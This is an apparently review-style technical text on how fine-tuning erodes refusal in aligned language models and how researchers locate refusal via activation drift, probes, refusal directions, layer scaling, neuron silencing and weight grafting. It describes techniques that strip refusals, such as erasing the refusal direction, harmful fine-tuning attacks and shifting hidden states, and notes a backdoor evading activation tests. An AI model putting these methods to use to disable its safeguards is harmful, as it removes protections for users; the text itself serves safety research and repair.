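Suppose three harmful prompts have the states (4, 3), (4, 0) and (4, −3), and the first coordinate lies along the refusal direction. Four possible effects of fine-tuning give these readings:

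| Effect of fine-tuning | Mean cosine | CKA | Mean change in projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 3 from every first coordinate | 0.88 | 1 | −3 |
| Doubles every state | 1 | 1 | +4 |
| Reverses the sign of every second coordinate | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps the second coordinates of the first two prompts | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, every harmful prompt has moved away from refusal, yet CKA on these prompts registers nothing.

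The refusal direction can change during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputes it as training on ordinary instructions proceeds and measures its cosine similarity with the original. In three models, the direction drifted fastest early in training, and the drift was consistently strong in the deeper layers. The estimated direction also varies slightly with the sample of prompts, so these cosines need to be compared with those produced by resampling alone. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), resampling the prompts gave cosines above 0.9 in most cases, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models, so a cosine of 0.75 in one of those layers could be due to sampling noise.

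### Setting harmful prompts against harmless ones

Fine-tuning changes hidden states for many reasons unrelated to safety. A model that has learned to begin every answer with a long chain of reasoning will have different hidden states before it answers any request, harmful or harmless. If a developer measures drift only on harmful prompts, this change of format looks like lost safety.

The choice of prompts can also hide a change. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned towards particular personalities. On a personality questionnaire, cosine similarity fell steadily with depth, with larger drops after about layer 16. On school mathematics problems, the same comparison showed no significant difference.

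Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, build the contrast into their measure. They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 harmless examples of worked reasoning. The share of harmful requests the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. The effect did not appear in Qwen2.5-14B, in Gemma or Ministral models of similar size, or in the 3B model trained on a different mathematics set.

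For each layer they computed the CKA distance between the original and fine-tuned models on 300 harmful prompts from HEx-PHI, the set that Qi and colleagues introduced, and on 300 harmless Alpaca prompts. They then divided the harmful distance by the harmless one. A few layers show why the division matters:

| Model | Layer | Distance, harmful | Distance, harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
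| | 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 |
| | 35 (last) | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 |
| 7B | 6 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 1.33 |
| | 17 | 0.220 | 0.147 | 1.50 |
| | 27 (last) | 0.326 | 0.424 | 0.77 |

On harmful prompts, activations drifted most in the last layer of both models. But harmless prompts produced about as much drift in that layer of the 3B model, and more in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety-specific change is concentrated in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model.

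These bands are less clear-cut than they sound, because where they fall depends on how large a distance must be before it counts. Layer 6 of the 3B model has almost the same ratio as layer 23, but Zhu and colleagues set it aside as noise because both of its distances are tiny. In the 7B model, layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 have ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, higher than the 1.25 at layer 19, which is inside the chosen band.

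The ratio may also be confounded by how similar the prompts in each set are to one another. CKA distance reflects how much the states move relative to how far apart the prompts already are. If harmful prompts lie closer together than Alpaca's instructions do, the same disturbance will produce a larger distance for them and a ratio above 1. Computing the ratio for fine-tuned models that kept their refusals would show how much of it comes from the prompts.

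Zhu and colleagues also measured the change in projection onto a refusal direction. They built the direction from 520 harmful requests, each paired once with a stock refusal and once with a compliant reply. In the 7B model, the states in layers 15 to 19 moved away from refusal by 7.08 on average. In the 3B model, the movement changed sign from layer to layer and averaged close to zero, although it had lost a similar amount of safety.

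They report that prompts with larger shifts away from refusal also lost more safety, with rank correlations of 0.475 and 0.277. The positive sign is puzzling because they define a shift away from refusal as negative, so it should correlate negatively with a rise in harmfulness. The correlations support the claim only if the researchers subtracted the fine-tuned model's harmfulness from the original's, and the description doesn't make clear whether they did.

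### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. It usually computes a weighted sum of the state's numbers and compares the result with a threshold. High accuracy means the hidden state contains information about the label, though the model may not use it.

At each layer, Zhu and colleagues trained one probe to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another to predict which of the 300 harmful prompts the model would refuse. They trained new probes for each model. The harm probe scored about 0.98 before and after fine-tuning in both models. After fine-tuning, the refusal probe did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harmful requests but no longer act on that information.

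The refusal probe's accuracy had little room to fall because the original 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 prompts, so always guessing "refuse" was right about 91% of the time. The probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, with an accuracy of 0.923 against 0.917, a difference of about two prompts. After fine-tuning, the probe's accuracy fell to the baseline. The paper's introduction instead describes the refusal rate as falling from over 90% to chance, but the fine-tuned models still withheld harmful help on roughly 75 to 80% of the prompts.

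That fall may also have another cause. If the model decides whether to comply while it writes a reasoning trace, a probe that reads the state before the first word would detect little of that decision. After fine-tuning, the 3B model opened 46% of its answers with a trace, and the 7B model 60%. About 40% of the answers with a trace were harmful, compared with 2% and 4% of those without one. The 14B model fits this explanation, since it almost never wrote such traces and kept its safety, and the peak score of its refusal probe rose slightly, from 0.95 to 0.97.

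### A probe frozen before fine-tuning

A probe refitted on the fine-tuned model can find information that has moved to new directions, which later layers may no longer use in the same way. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, avoid this problem by training a probe on the original model and applying it unchanged after an attack. They trained the probe to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless ones, at four depths in each of six aligned models. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 100 harmful examples, and using all 100 removed nearly all refusals.

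The frozen probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.892 to 0.997 across 24 combinations of depth and attack on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.750 to 0.995 across all six models at 100 examples.

Even so, with its old threshold, the probe classified at most 60% of the prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 combinations of model, depth and training run at the highest dose. AUROC can stay high when this happens because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if harmful prompts score 4 and 5, harmless ones score 0 and 1, and the threshold is 2.5, subtracting 3 from every score preserves the order but puts every harmful prompt below the threshold. Accuracy tended to be lower where the scores had shifted more (rank correlation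 −0.80).

Lee and colleagues tried to reset the threshold using only harmless prompts. On fresh prompts for Llama, this raised mean balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, from 0.602 to 0.713. The reset partly recovers a detector but doesn't make the model refuse.

Two controls limit what can be concluded from the surviving separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues fitted and tested the main probe on the same prompts, which makes high scores easier to reach. With separate prompts, the frozen probe scored 0.824 to 0.942 on the attacked Llama models, while a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.813. They also trained probes on activations from three base models without safety training, which scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. Most of this separation therefore comes from pretraining, and finding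 it intact after fine-tuning is not evidence that safety training has survived.

The wording of the prompts may also explain Zhu and colleagues' steady 0.98. Lee and colleagues found that word frequencies alone separate AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's with an AUROC of 0.992, so they took both of their own classes from a single collection. HEx-PHI and Alpaca also come from different sources, so a probe trained on them may be detecting vocabulary differences that almost any fine-tuning would leave in place.

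### The end of the request and the start of the answer

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, applied frozen probes to 138 models fine-tuned from eight chat models on harmless data. They read each model's activations at two tokens, the last of the request and the last of the chat template. They counted refusal as weakened if fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points, which it did in 84 cases.

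They measured separation as the gap between the mean scores of the two classes, divided by the spread within the classes. The table gives the median share of the original model's separation that remained in the deeper layers:

| What the probe reads | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
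|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refitted probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, prompts from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of the request, frozen probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Harmless fine-tuning left the separation between harmful and harmless requests almost unchanged at the last token of the request, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, most of the separation disappeared where refusal had weakened. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. The old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the end of the template and at most 3% at the end of the request. The refitted probe recovered part of the loss, so some of the information had moved to new directions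 and some had disappeared.

The last row of the table is a control for general change. A probe for the length of a request, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost separation at the template's last token, even in models that still refused. The model computes the first word of its answer from this token, so all fine-tuning disturbs it. The harmfulness separation followed refusal much more closely. Within each of the eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusal kept less of the harmfulness separation than every fine-tune that did not.

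This result also explains the mixed behaviour of Lee and colleagues' probe, which read the last token of the input. After both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, the probe's scores stay in largely the same order, but the threshold no longer works.

The two groups of fine-tunes began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model, and the separation was lowest in the last third. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation had already halved after 25 of 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. A developer could therefore use the measure as an early warning, but only to compare versions of one model, because some Gemma versions that still refused kept less separation (0.42 to 0.50) than Qwen3-32B versions with weakened refusal (0.57 to 0.76).

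The shift tracks the lost refusals request by request, though Cao and colleagues do not claim that it causes them. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones averaged 1 before fine-tuning, the harmful requests that a model answered after fine-tuning had a median of 0.39, and those it still refused had a median of 0.62.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from the logit lens, which passes the hidden state after each layer straight to the model's output step to show which next words score highest at that depth. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant openings rose earlier and ended higher.

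### Reading the subject of a fine-tune

Model diffing, a broader name for comparing a model before and after training, can reveal what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states at each of the first five tokens, then translated the averages into words and added them to the fine-tuned model to see what it would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary".

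They gave these results to an AI agent that knew nothing about the training data. The agent could ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 narrow fine-tunes. An agent without the activation differences identified only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The method measures only the middle layer, so it doesn't show how drift varies across layers or help a developer choose which ones to repair. It also depends on narrow training data. General chat training left little or no detectable trace, and mixing an equal amount of ordinary web text into narrow data removed most of the trace. Instruction sets like Alpaca and Dolly are broad, so a model that has lost refusals after training on them could well show little or no trace.

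*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors, directions in activation space that correspond to character traits, form early in pretraining and still steer the model's behaviour after alignment. This supports the lesson of the base-model control that a direction can affect an aligned model's behaviour even if alignment training did not create it.

### Tracing an activation change back to the weights

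Activation drift shows what all the weight changes together do to a particular kind of prompt, and in which direction. It does not show which weights are responsible, because each layer passes its changes on to the next. Let f be a layer of the reference model and g the same layer after fine-tuning, with inputs h and h′. The change in the layer's output splits exactly into two parts:

g(h′) − f(h) = [g(h′) − f(h′)] + [f(h′) − f(h)]

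A layer's output can drift because its own weights changed or because earlier layers changed its input. A developer can separate the two effects by running the reference model's version of the layer on the input that the layer receives in the fine-tuned model. Without this step, a plot of drift against depth tends to make late layers look responsible for changes that began earlier.

*HARC* (2026) used safety training on a band of Llama layers, around 25 to 28, to bring the directions for harmfulness and refusal closer together. The two directions also stayed closer in the layers after the band.

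Zhu and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by penalising movement along the refusal direction during fine-tuning. In the 7B model, they applied the penalty only at layers 15 to 19, but the mean shift at layers 20 to 24 also fell, from −15.91 to −0.09. This suggests that the shift in those later layers had mostly carried over from earlier ones. In the 3B model, a penalty at layers 20 to 26 left the shift in later layers about as large as before. A developer could not have predicted which outcome to expect from the original drift profiles alone.

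Inheritance also complicates a result from Guo and colleagues. They replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state after the final layer with the aligned model's, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant ones, and they identify the final layer as the dominant cause of the change. But that state contains everything the earlier layers wrote, and only the output step follows it, so replacing it would restore most of the lead no matter which layer the damage began in.

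Their separate measurement on the weights is more specific to that layer. It estimates how sharply the model's probability of refusing responds to small changes in each matrix. In the final layer's MLP down matrix, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz. The rise doesn't necessarily mean the matrix was damaged, because changes elsewhere in the network can also make it more sensitive.

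Comparing weights can also cover every possible input, because a layer whose weights are unchanged still computes the same function. When Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers during an attack, the original and attacked models stayed identical through those layers, so any change in activations had to begin above them. Activation tests cover only the prompts the developer tried. A model fine-tuned to misbehave after a secret phrase could pass all of them if none contained the phrase, but its weights would still differ from the reference model's.

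## Locating refusal from activations and layer scaling

Drift measures show what fine-tuning changed, but not which layers the aligned model relied on to refuse. Several groups have looked for those layers in the aligned model itself.

The claim that refusal sits in certain layers can mean different things. It can mean that hidden states in those layers differ between harmful and harmless prompts, so harm can be read from them. It can mean that the layers compute refusal, so changing what they do changes whether the model refuses. Or it can mean that safety training changed their weights. None of these implies the others. For example, once one layer has detected harm, later layers usually carry that information whether or not they use it. Safety training might also leave the pretrained weights that detect harm unchanged and alter only a later layer that turns detection into refusal.

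### Where normal and malicious prompts diverge

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to locate refusal. It defines safety layers as a small run of consecutive middle layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones, and describes a two-stage search for them.

The first stage runs 100 normal and 100 malicious prompts through the aligned model and records the hidden state at the last token after every layer. It then draws random pairs of prompts, some with two normal prompts and others with one normal and one malicious. At each layer, it averages the cosine similarity over each kind of pair and converts the two averages to angles. For example, if normal pairs average 0.95 and mixed pairs 0.90, the angles are 18.2° and 25.8°, a gap of 7.6°.

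The gap follows a similar course in all four models examined. The two curves almost coincide in the early layers and begin to separate somewhere in the middle. The gap later levels off. The layers between the first separation and the levelling off are the initial estimate of the safety layers.

This pattern is easy to reproduce. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the analysis with nine other sets of malicious prompts and found the same phases at closely matching depths. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also reports the divergence, using instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from jailbreak attacks. However, Li, Su and colleagues varied only the malicious prompts and kept the normal ones the same. A useful control would compare ordinary instructions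 with harmless ones on a single distinctive subject, such as cooking, because those might also diverge in the middle layers.

According to Gahyun Baek's slides on the safety-layers paper, Li, Yao and colleagues ran the same analysis on the base versions of three of their models (Phi-3 has no public base version) and attributed safety layers to alignment training based on the results. This appears at first to conflict with the findings of Lee and colleagues, whose probes on base models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as probes on aligned models.

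The two results are compatible because the angle between hidden states depends on the size of their harm-related part, while a probe can detect that part even when it is small. Suppose every prompt's state has a common part of length 10, and malicious prompts add an orthogonal part of length 1. The angle between a normal and a malicious prompt's states is 5.7°. If a later layer increases the added part to 5, the angle grows to 26.6°, but a probe could separate the prompts perfectly in both cases. Alignment training may therefore enlarge a distinction that the base model already makes.

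Nearly identical cosine similarity curves in the early layers do not show that those layers hold no readable information about harm. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal* concludes that the lower layers "cannot identify malicious content", which is a stronger claim than cosine similarity can support. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, reports that probes on intermediate hidden states reach up to 99% accuracy before the model has generated a word.

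The comparison with base models also does not show which weights alignment training changed, because a change to layer 3 could produce a gap that becomes visible only at layer 8.

### Scaling layers until over-refusal peaks

In the second stage, Li, Yao and colleagues multiply all the parameters in a group of consecutive layers by a constant *s* and count how many of 731 harmless queries the model then refuses. The queries contain dangerous-looking words, as in "How to kill a Python process?" Harmful prompts would make a less sensitive test, because an aligned model already refuses nearly all of them.

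The researchers assume that when *s* is above 1, adding a safety layer to the run should raise the number of refusals, while adding an unrelated layer should dilute the effect and lower the number. They hold one end of the run fixed, extend the other end one layer at a time, and place the boundary where refusals peak. If the count went 210, 260, 300, 280 as the last layer moved from 10 to 13, the boundary would be layer 12. When *s* is below 1, as with Phi-3 (*s* = 0.8), they look for the minimum instead.

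Baek lists the resulting bands. The last two columns follow from the number of layers in each model:

| Aligned model | Safety layers | Layers in the model | Share of all layers | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6 to 12 | 32 | 22% | 19% to 38% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6 to 14 | 32 | 28% | 19% to 44% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6 to 11 | 18 | 33% | 33% to 61% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11 to 15 | 32 | 16% | 34% to 47% |

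"Middle" is only approximate, since both Llama bands end before the halfway point. The exact boundaries are also less certain than the divergence in the activations, because Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage.

Scaling disturbs a layer's output more than the value of *s* suggests, because the layer applies several matrices in succession. With *s* = 1.2, scaling the value and output matrices multiplies the attention part's correction by 1.44. Scaling the query and key matrices also concentrates attention more heavily on a few tokens. In the MLP part, a signal passes through three scaled matrices, so the factor approaches 1.73 for strongly active units. Some of the change in refusals could therefore come from general disruption.

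Scaling a layer changes the model's behaviour, so it provides evidence that cosines cannot. But it doesn't separate detecting harm from deciding to refuse, because the number of refusals would rise whether the scaled layer reacts more strongly to the word "kill" or turns that reaction into a refusal more readily.

Searching for a peak also assumes that the safety layers are contiguous. If layer 13 lowered refusals and layer 20 raised them sharply, a search that stopped at the first peak would never reach layer 20.

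### A signed score for each layer

Scaling one layer at a time avoids this assumption. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) used selective scaling to find "safety-sensitive" layers, then used their hidden states to pick out fine-tuning examples likely to damage safety. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added a sign to distinguish layers that raise refusal when strengthened from layers that lower it.

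For each layer ℓ of the aligned model, they make one copy with the layer's attention and MLP weights multiplied by 1 + *a*, and another with the same weights multiplied by 1 − *a*. They count how many harmless but dangerous-looking prompts each copy refuses. If c⁺ is the count for the strengthened copy and c⁻ the count for the weakened one, the score is

κₗ = max over *a* of (c⁺ − c⁻)/*a*, with *a* = 0.1 or 0.2

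Suppose strengthening a layer by 10% gives 60 refusals and weakening it by 10% gives 48. The difference of 12, divided by 0.1, is 120. If the counts at 20% are 70 and 40, the result is 30/0.2, or 150, which is the layer's score.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a few layers had large positive or negative scores, and many scored close to zero. Zhang and colleagues repair the model by training new LoRA updates on only the layer with the highest score and the layer with the lowest.

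The formula takes the maximum, which favours positive values. If a layer's results are +10 at *a* = 0.1 and −150 at *a* = 0.2, its score is +10, although its largest effect is to lower refusal. Choosing the result with the largest absolute value would avoid this. Dividing by a small *a* also magnifies noise, so a chance difference of three refusals at *a* = 0.1 becomes a score of 30.

A score near zero also has two possible causes. The layer may hardly affect refusal, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, or strengthening and weakening it may have similar effects on the refusal count. For example, if the original model refuses 100 prompts and either change cuts that to 20, the difference is zero even though the layer strongly affects refusal. Reporting the original count beside the other two would reveal such cases.

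Negative scores are the hardest to interpret because every prompt in the test is harmless. Strengthening a layer that helps the model interpret "kill a Python process" correctly could prevent a mistaken refusal and lower the refusal count. The layer would then have a negative score without weakening refusal of harmful requests. Scoring the same layers on harmful prompts would show which negative-scoring layers also weaken that refusal.

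The score describes the model before fine-tuning. A layer with a high κ may barely change during a particular fine-tune, and restoring its weights would then have little effect.

### The refusal direction

Scaling alters everything a layer does. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, intervened on something much narrower, a single direction in the hidden state. They find it with a difference of means:

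r = (mean hidden state for harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state for harmless prompts)

Each combination of layer and token position after the request gives one candidate. The researchers test the candidates on separate prompts and keep the one that controls refusal best while changing other behaviour least. They may therefore choose a layer that separates the two kinds of prompt less widely than another layer does.

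Two interventions provide evidence that the direction mediates refusal. The first erases the direction by removing each hidden state's component along it. For example, if the direction lies along the first coordinate, the state (4, 3) becomes (0, 3). Erasure stopped models from refusing harmful requests. The second adds the direction to the hidden state, which made models refuse even harmless requests. Both effects appeared in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. These results show that the models' behaviour depends on the direction, which a probe's accuracy does not show.

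They do not show that refusal is computed at the layer where the researchers found the direction. Each layer adds its corrections to the hidden state, so, leaving out rescaling, the state that enters layer ℓ is a sum over everything before it:

hₗ = h₀ + Σ (Attentionₖ + MLPₖ), for k from 0 to ℓ − 1

The component along r is a sum of the same kind. Suppose a harmful prompt's activation has a component of 6 when it enters layer 12, of which layer 5 contributed 1, layer 8 contributed 3 and layer 10 contributed 2. A researcher who reads the direction at that point is measuring what layers 5, 8 and 10 contributed. The layers that respond to the component and produce the refusal come later. Erasure does not reveal which of those later layers matter, because it normally applies at every layer.

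Only the embedding matrix, which supplies h₀, and each layer's attention output and MLP down matrices write directly to the hidden state. Arditi and colleagues also built the erasure into the weights by modifying all of these matrices. Other matrices can affect the hidden state only through them. In the Safe LoRA experiments, for instance, Hsu and colleagues trained updates to the query and value matrices, so any loss of refusal had to pass through output matrices whose weights stayed the same. The matrix that writes a changed refusal signal can therefore differ from the one that fine-tuning changed, even within one layer.

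### Several directions, and cones of them

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that refusal depends on more than one direction. They search for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting mean activations. The search rewards a direction if adding it makes refusal more likely and erasing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests. It also penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

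The new directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference of means, and in some tests better, with fewer side effects. Without intervention, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. Its score fell to 52.8 when the difference-of-means direction was erased and to 56.7 when the new direction was erased. The difference of means therefore captures something besides refusal, as expected if the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in other ways.

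Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They take several orthogonal vectors b₁ to bₙ and consider every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

These combinations form a cone, and the search adjusts the vectors until every direction in the cone controls refusal. If there are two vectors, b₁ and b₂, then adding either one or any mixture of them, such as b₁ + b₂, must strengthen refusal. Adding b₁ − b₂ doesn't have to, because subtracting b₂ could cancel the effect of b₁. The researchers found cones of several dimensions. The project page *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs* reports that in the Qwen2.5 family, performance fell faster in smaller models as the number of dimensions grew, so larger models seem to support cones with more dimensions.

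Orthogonal vectors may still depend on each other. Because later layers are nonlinear, erasing b₁ at an early layer may reduce how much of b₂ they produce. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, representational independence, under which intervening on one direction leaves the other unaffected across layers. They found several refusal directions that meet this requirement and concluded that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

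That last step is somewhat doubtful, because a search through thousands of dimensions can find a direction that forces a refusal when a researcher pushes the hidden state along it, even if ordinary harmful prompts hardly move the state that way. Measuring how far ordinary prompts move the state along each direction would help to distinguish the mechanisms the model normally uses to refuse from directions that cause refusal only when a researcher intervenes.

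The finding still weakens two inferences about layers. The signed projection described earlier can miss a loss of refusal, because a fine-tuned model's states may keep their position along one refusal direction but move along another. The best layer for a single direction also depends partly on the method used to find that direction. For many models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, most difference-of-means candidates had side effects too large to be useful, whereas the gradient search lets the researcher choose the layer and limit side effects there.

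### Depth profiles of safety neurons

Another method counts the individual neurons that respond to harmful prompts. In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as one row of a gate or up matrix in an MLP. They record every neuron's activation at the last token of 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, 200 harmless instructions from Alpaca and 200 general-knowledge exam questions from MMLU.

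A neuron has to pass three filters. Its mean activation must be higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The difference must be statistically significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. The neuron must also not respond strongly to exam questions, which the researchers check with the ratio

(exam mean − harmless mean) / (harmful mean − harmless mean)

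A neuron with means of 0.2 for harmless prompts, 1.2 for harmful ones and 0.4 for exam questions has a ratio of 0.2, so the researchers keep it. If its exam mean were 0.9, the ratio would be 0.7, above the limit of 0.5, and they would exclude it. They rank the remaining neurons by AUROC and keep the top 2,500, which is 0.23% of all such neurons in Qwen2.5-7B.

The selected neurons are nearly absent from the early layers of all three models for which *Tripwire* reports profiles. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, their number rises sharply around layers 8 to 14, peaks in layers 12 to 16 and then declines. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, it rises sharply around layer 13, and most of the neurons lie in layers 15 to 21, well past the middle of the network. A range of layers found in a Llama model would therefore be a poor guide to where these neurons lie in Qwen.

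These profiles depend largely on the fixed budget of 2,500 neurons. Zhao and colleagues note that activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ statistically on almost every neuron, so they rank the neurons instead of setting an AUROC threshold. Harm is therefore weakly detectable almost everywhere, and the profiles show where the strongest detectors are. Some of these may be detecting the style of HarmBench, since the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in comparisons of AdvBench with Alpaca.

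A further experiment tests whether the neurons affect behaviour. The researchers held all the selected neurons at their average values for harmful prompts, whatever the actual request, and measured how often four kinds of jailbreak succeeded. Over-refusal is the share of ordinary MT-Bench requests that the model declined:

| Model | Jailbreak success before | Jailbreak success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
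|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 12.5% |

Activating these neurons is enough to trigger refusals, including unwanted ones, so they do more than indicate harm. But the experiment held the neurons active in every layer at once, so it does not show that those near the peak matter more than the others. Repeating it with one group of layers at a time would test this.

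### Evidence for earlier layers

*SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, December 2025), an earlier paper by three of *Tripwire*'s four authors, gave a different account of where refusal sits. It removed runs of consecutive layers from aligned models and checked whether the shortened models gave harmful answers to AdvBench prompts that the full models had refused. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which removing a run that included it had this effect.

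In Llama-2-7B, the score peaked at about 0.76 in layer 2. It fell steeply from layer 3 to layer 5, then declined more slowly, and was close to zero beyond layer 13. The researchers conclude that layers 2 to 12 contain the decisive pathways and distinguish harmful content from harmless content.

These scores may be somewhat inflated. In a model with 32 layers, a run of two layers can start at 31 places, and a prompt counts if removing any of these runs produces a harmful answer. A layer's score also counts successful runs that include it, even if the effect came from removing a neighbouring layer.

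Removing an early layer also affects every later one. The shortened model must still have worked to some extent, since the judge found its answers harmful and not merely garbled, but it may have failed to detect what kind of request it was given. In that case, layer 2 supplies something that detection needs, and the model may compute refusal in a much later layer.

The same researchers also tried two narrower interventions on separate groups of seven layers. They silenced neurons that a probe had marked as critical for safety, or shifted the hidden states of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that Llama-2-7B then answered, starting from zero:

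| Layers | Silencing neurons | Shifting hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12 to 18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22 to 28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |
| All layers | 46.8% | 92.8% |

Zhao, Li and Sun say these results confirm that early-to-middle layers matter more. The late neurons clearly mattered least, but the difference between the early and middle groups is 14 prompts out of 500, which could be due to chance. Shifting the hidden states worked in more than half of cases at any depth, so this test hardly distinguishes between layers. The neurons also had a much larger effect together than the three groups had separately, which suggests that layers can partly compensate for one another.

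*SoK* selects neurons by the size of their weights in a probe. *Tripwire*, a later paper by the same team, argues that such weights are unreliable when a layer has more neurons than there are prompts, because many different sets of weights then fit the data equally well. *SoK* is open to this objection because it used 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while each hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries.

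Llama-2-7B appears in the safety-layers paper, *Tripwire* and *SoK*, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| What the researchers measured | Layers in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|
| Divergence of normal and malicious prompts, with boundaries set by scaling | 6 to 14 |
| Number of neurons that best separate harmful from harmless prompts | Peak at 12 to 16 |
| Harmful answers after removal of layers | 2 to 12, with a peak at 2 |

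The ranges overlap, but their peaks are at least ten layers apart. The peaks could reflect successive steps of one process, in which early layers prepare the information, the signal of harm grows over the following layers, and the most selective neurons respond once it is strong. One could test this by removing layer 2 and recording whether the neurons in layers 12 to 16 still respond to harmful prompts. If they stopped responding, detection would depend on layer 2. If they still responded but the model complied, layer 2 would affect refusal in some other way.

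## Locating refusal by swapping or removing weights

Restoring a layer means copying or blending weights from one model into another. In a transplant experiment, researchers copy some weights from a donor model that refuses harmful requests into a recipient of the same architecture that answers them, then count the refusals. This is the most direct test for layer restoration because it makes the same kind of change as a repair. Probes and scaling scores give only indirect evidence of what restoring a given set of weights would do.

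If D holds the donor's weights and R the recipient's, the hybrid is

W = m·D + (1 − m)·R

where m is 1 for every weight that the researcher copies and 0 for the rest. This is a blend with a separate α for each weight, restricted to the values 0 and 1.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call the operation grafting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 classification tasks and searched for a tiny set of weights that would transfer each skill when copied into the pretrained model. Copying 0.01% of the weights recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Copying the same number of weights, chosen by how far they had moved during training, worked much worse. When the researchers set all other weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model lost the skill even if they kept 90%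 of the weights, so removing weights and transplanting them can give different results. But models trained with AdamW, a very common training algorithm for language models, had no such small sets unless the researchers penalised changes to the weights during training.

### Two donors and two recipients

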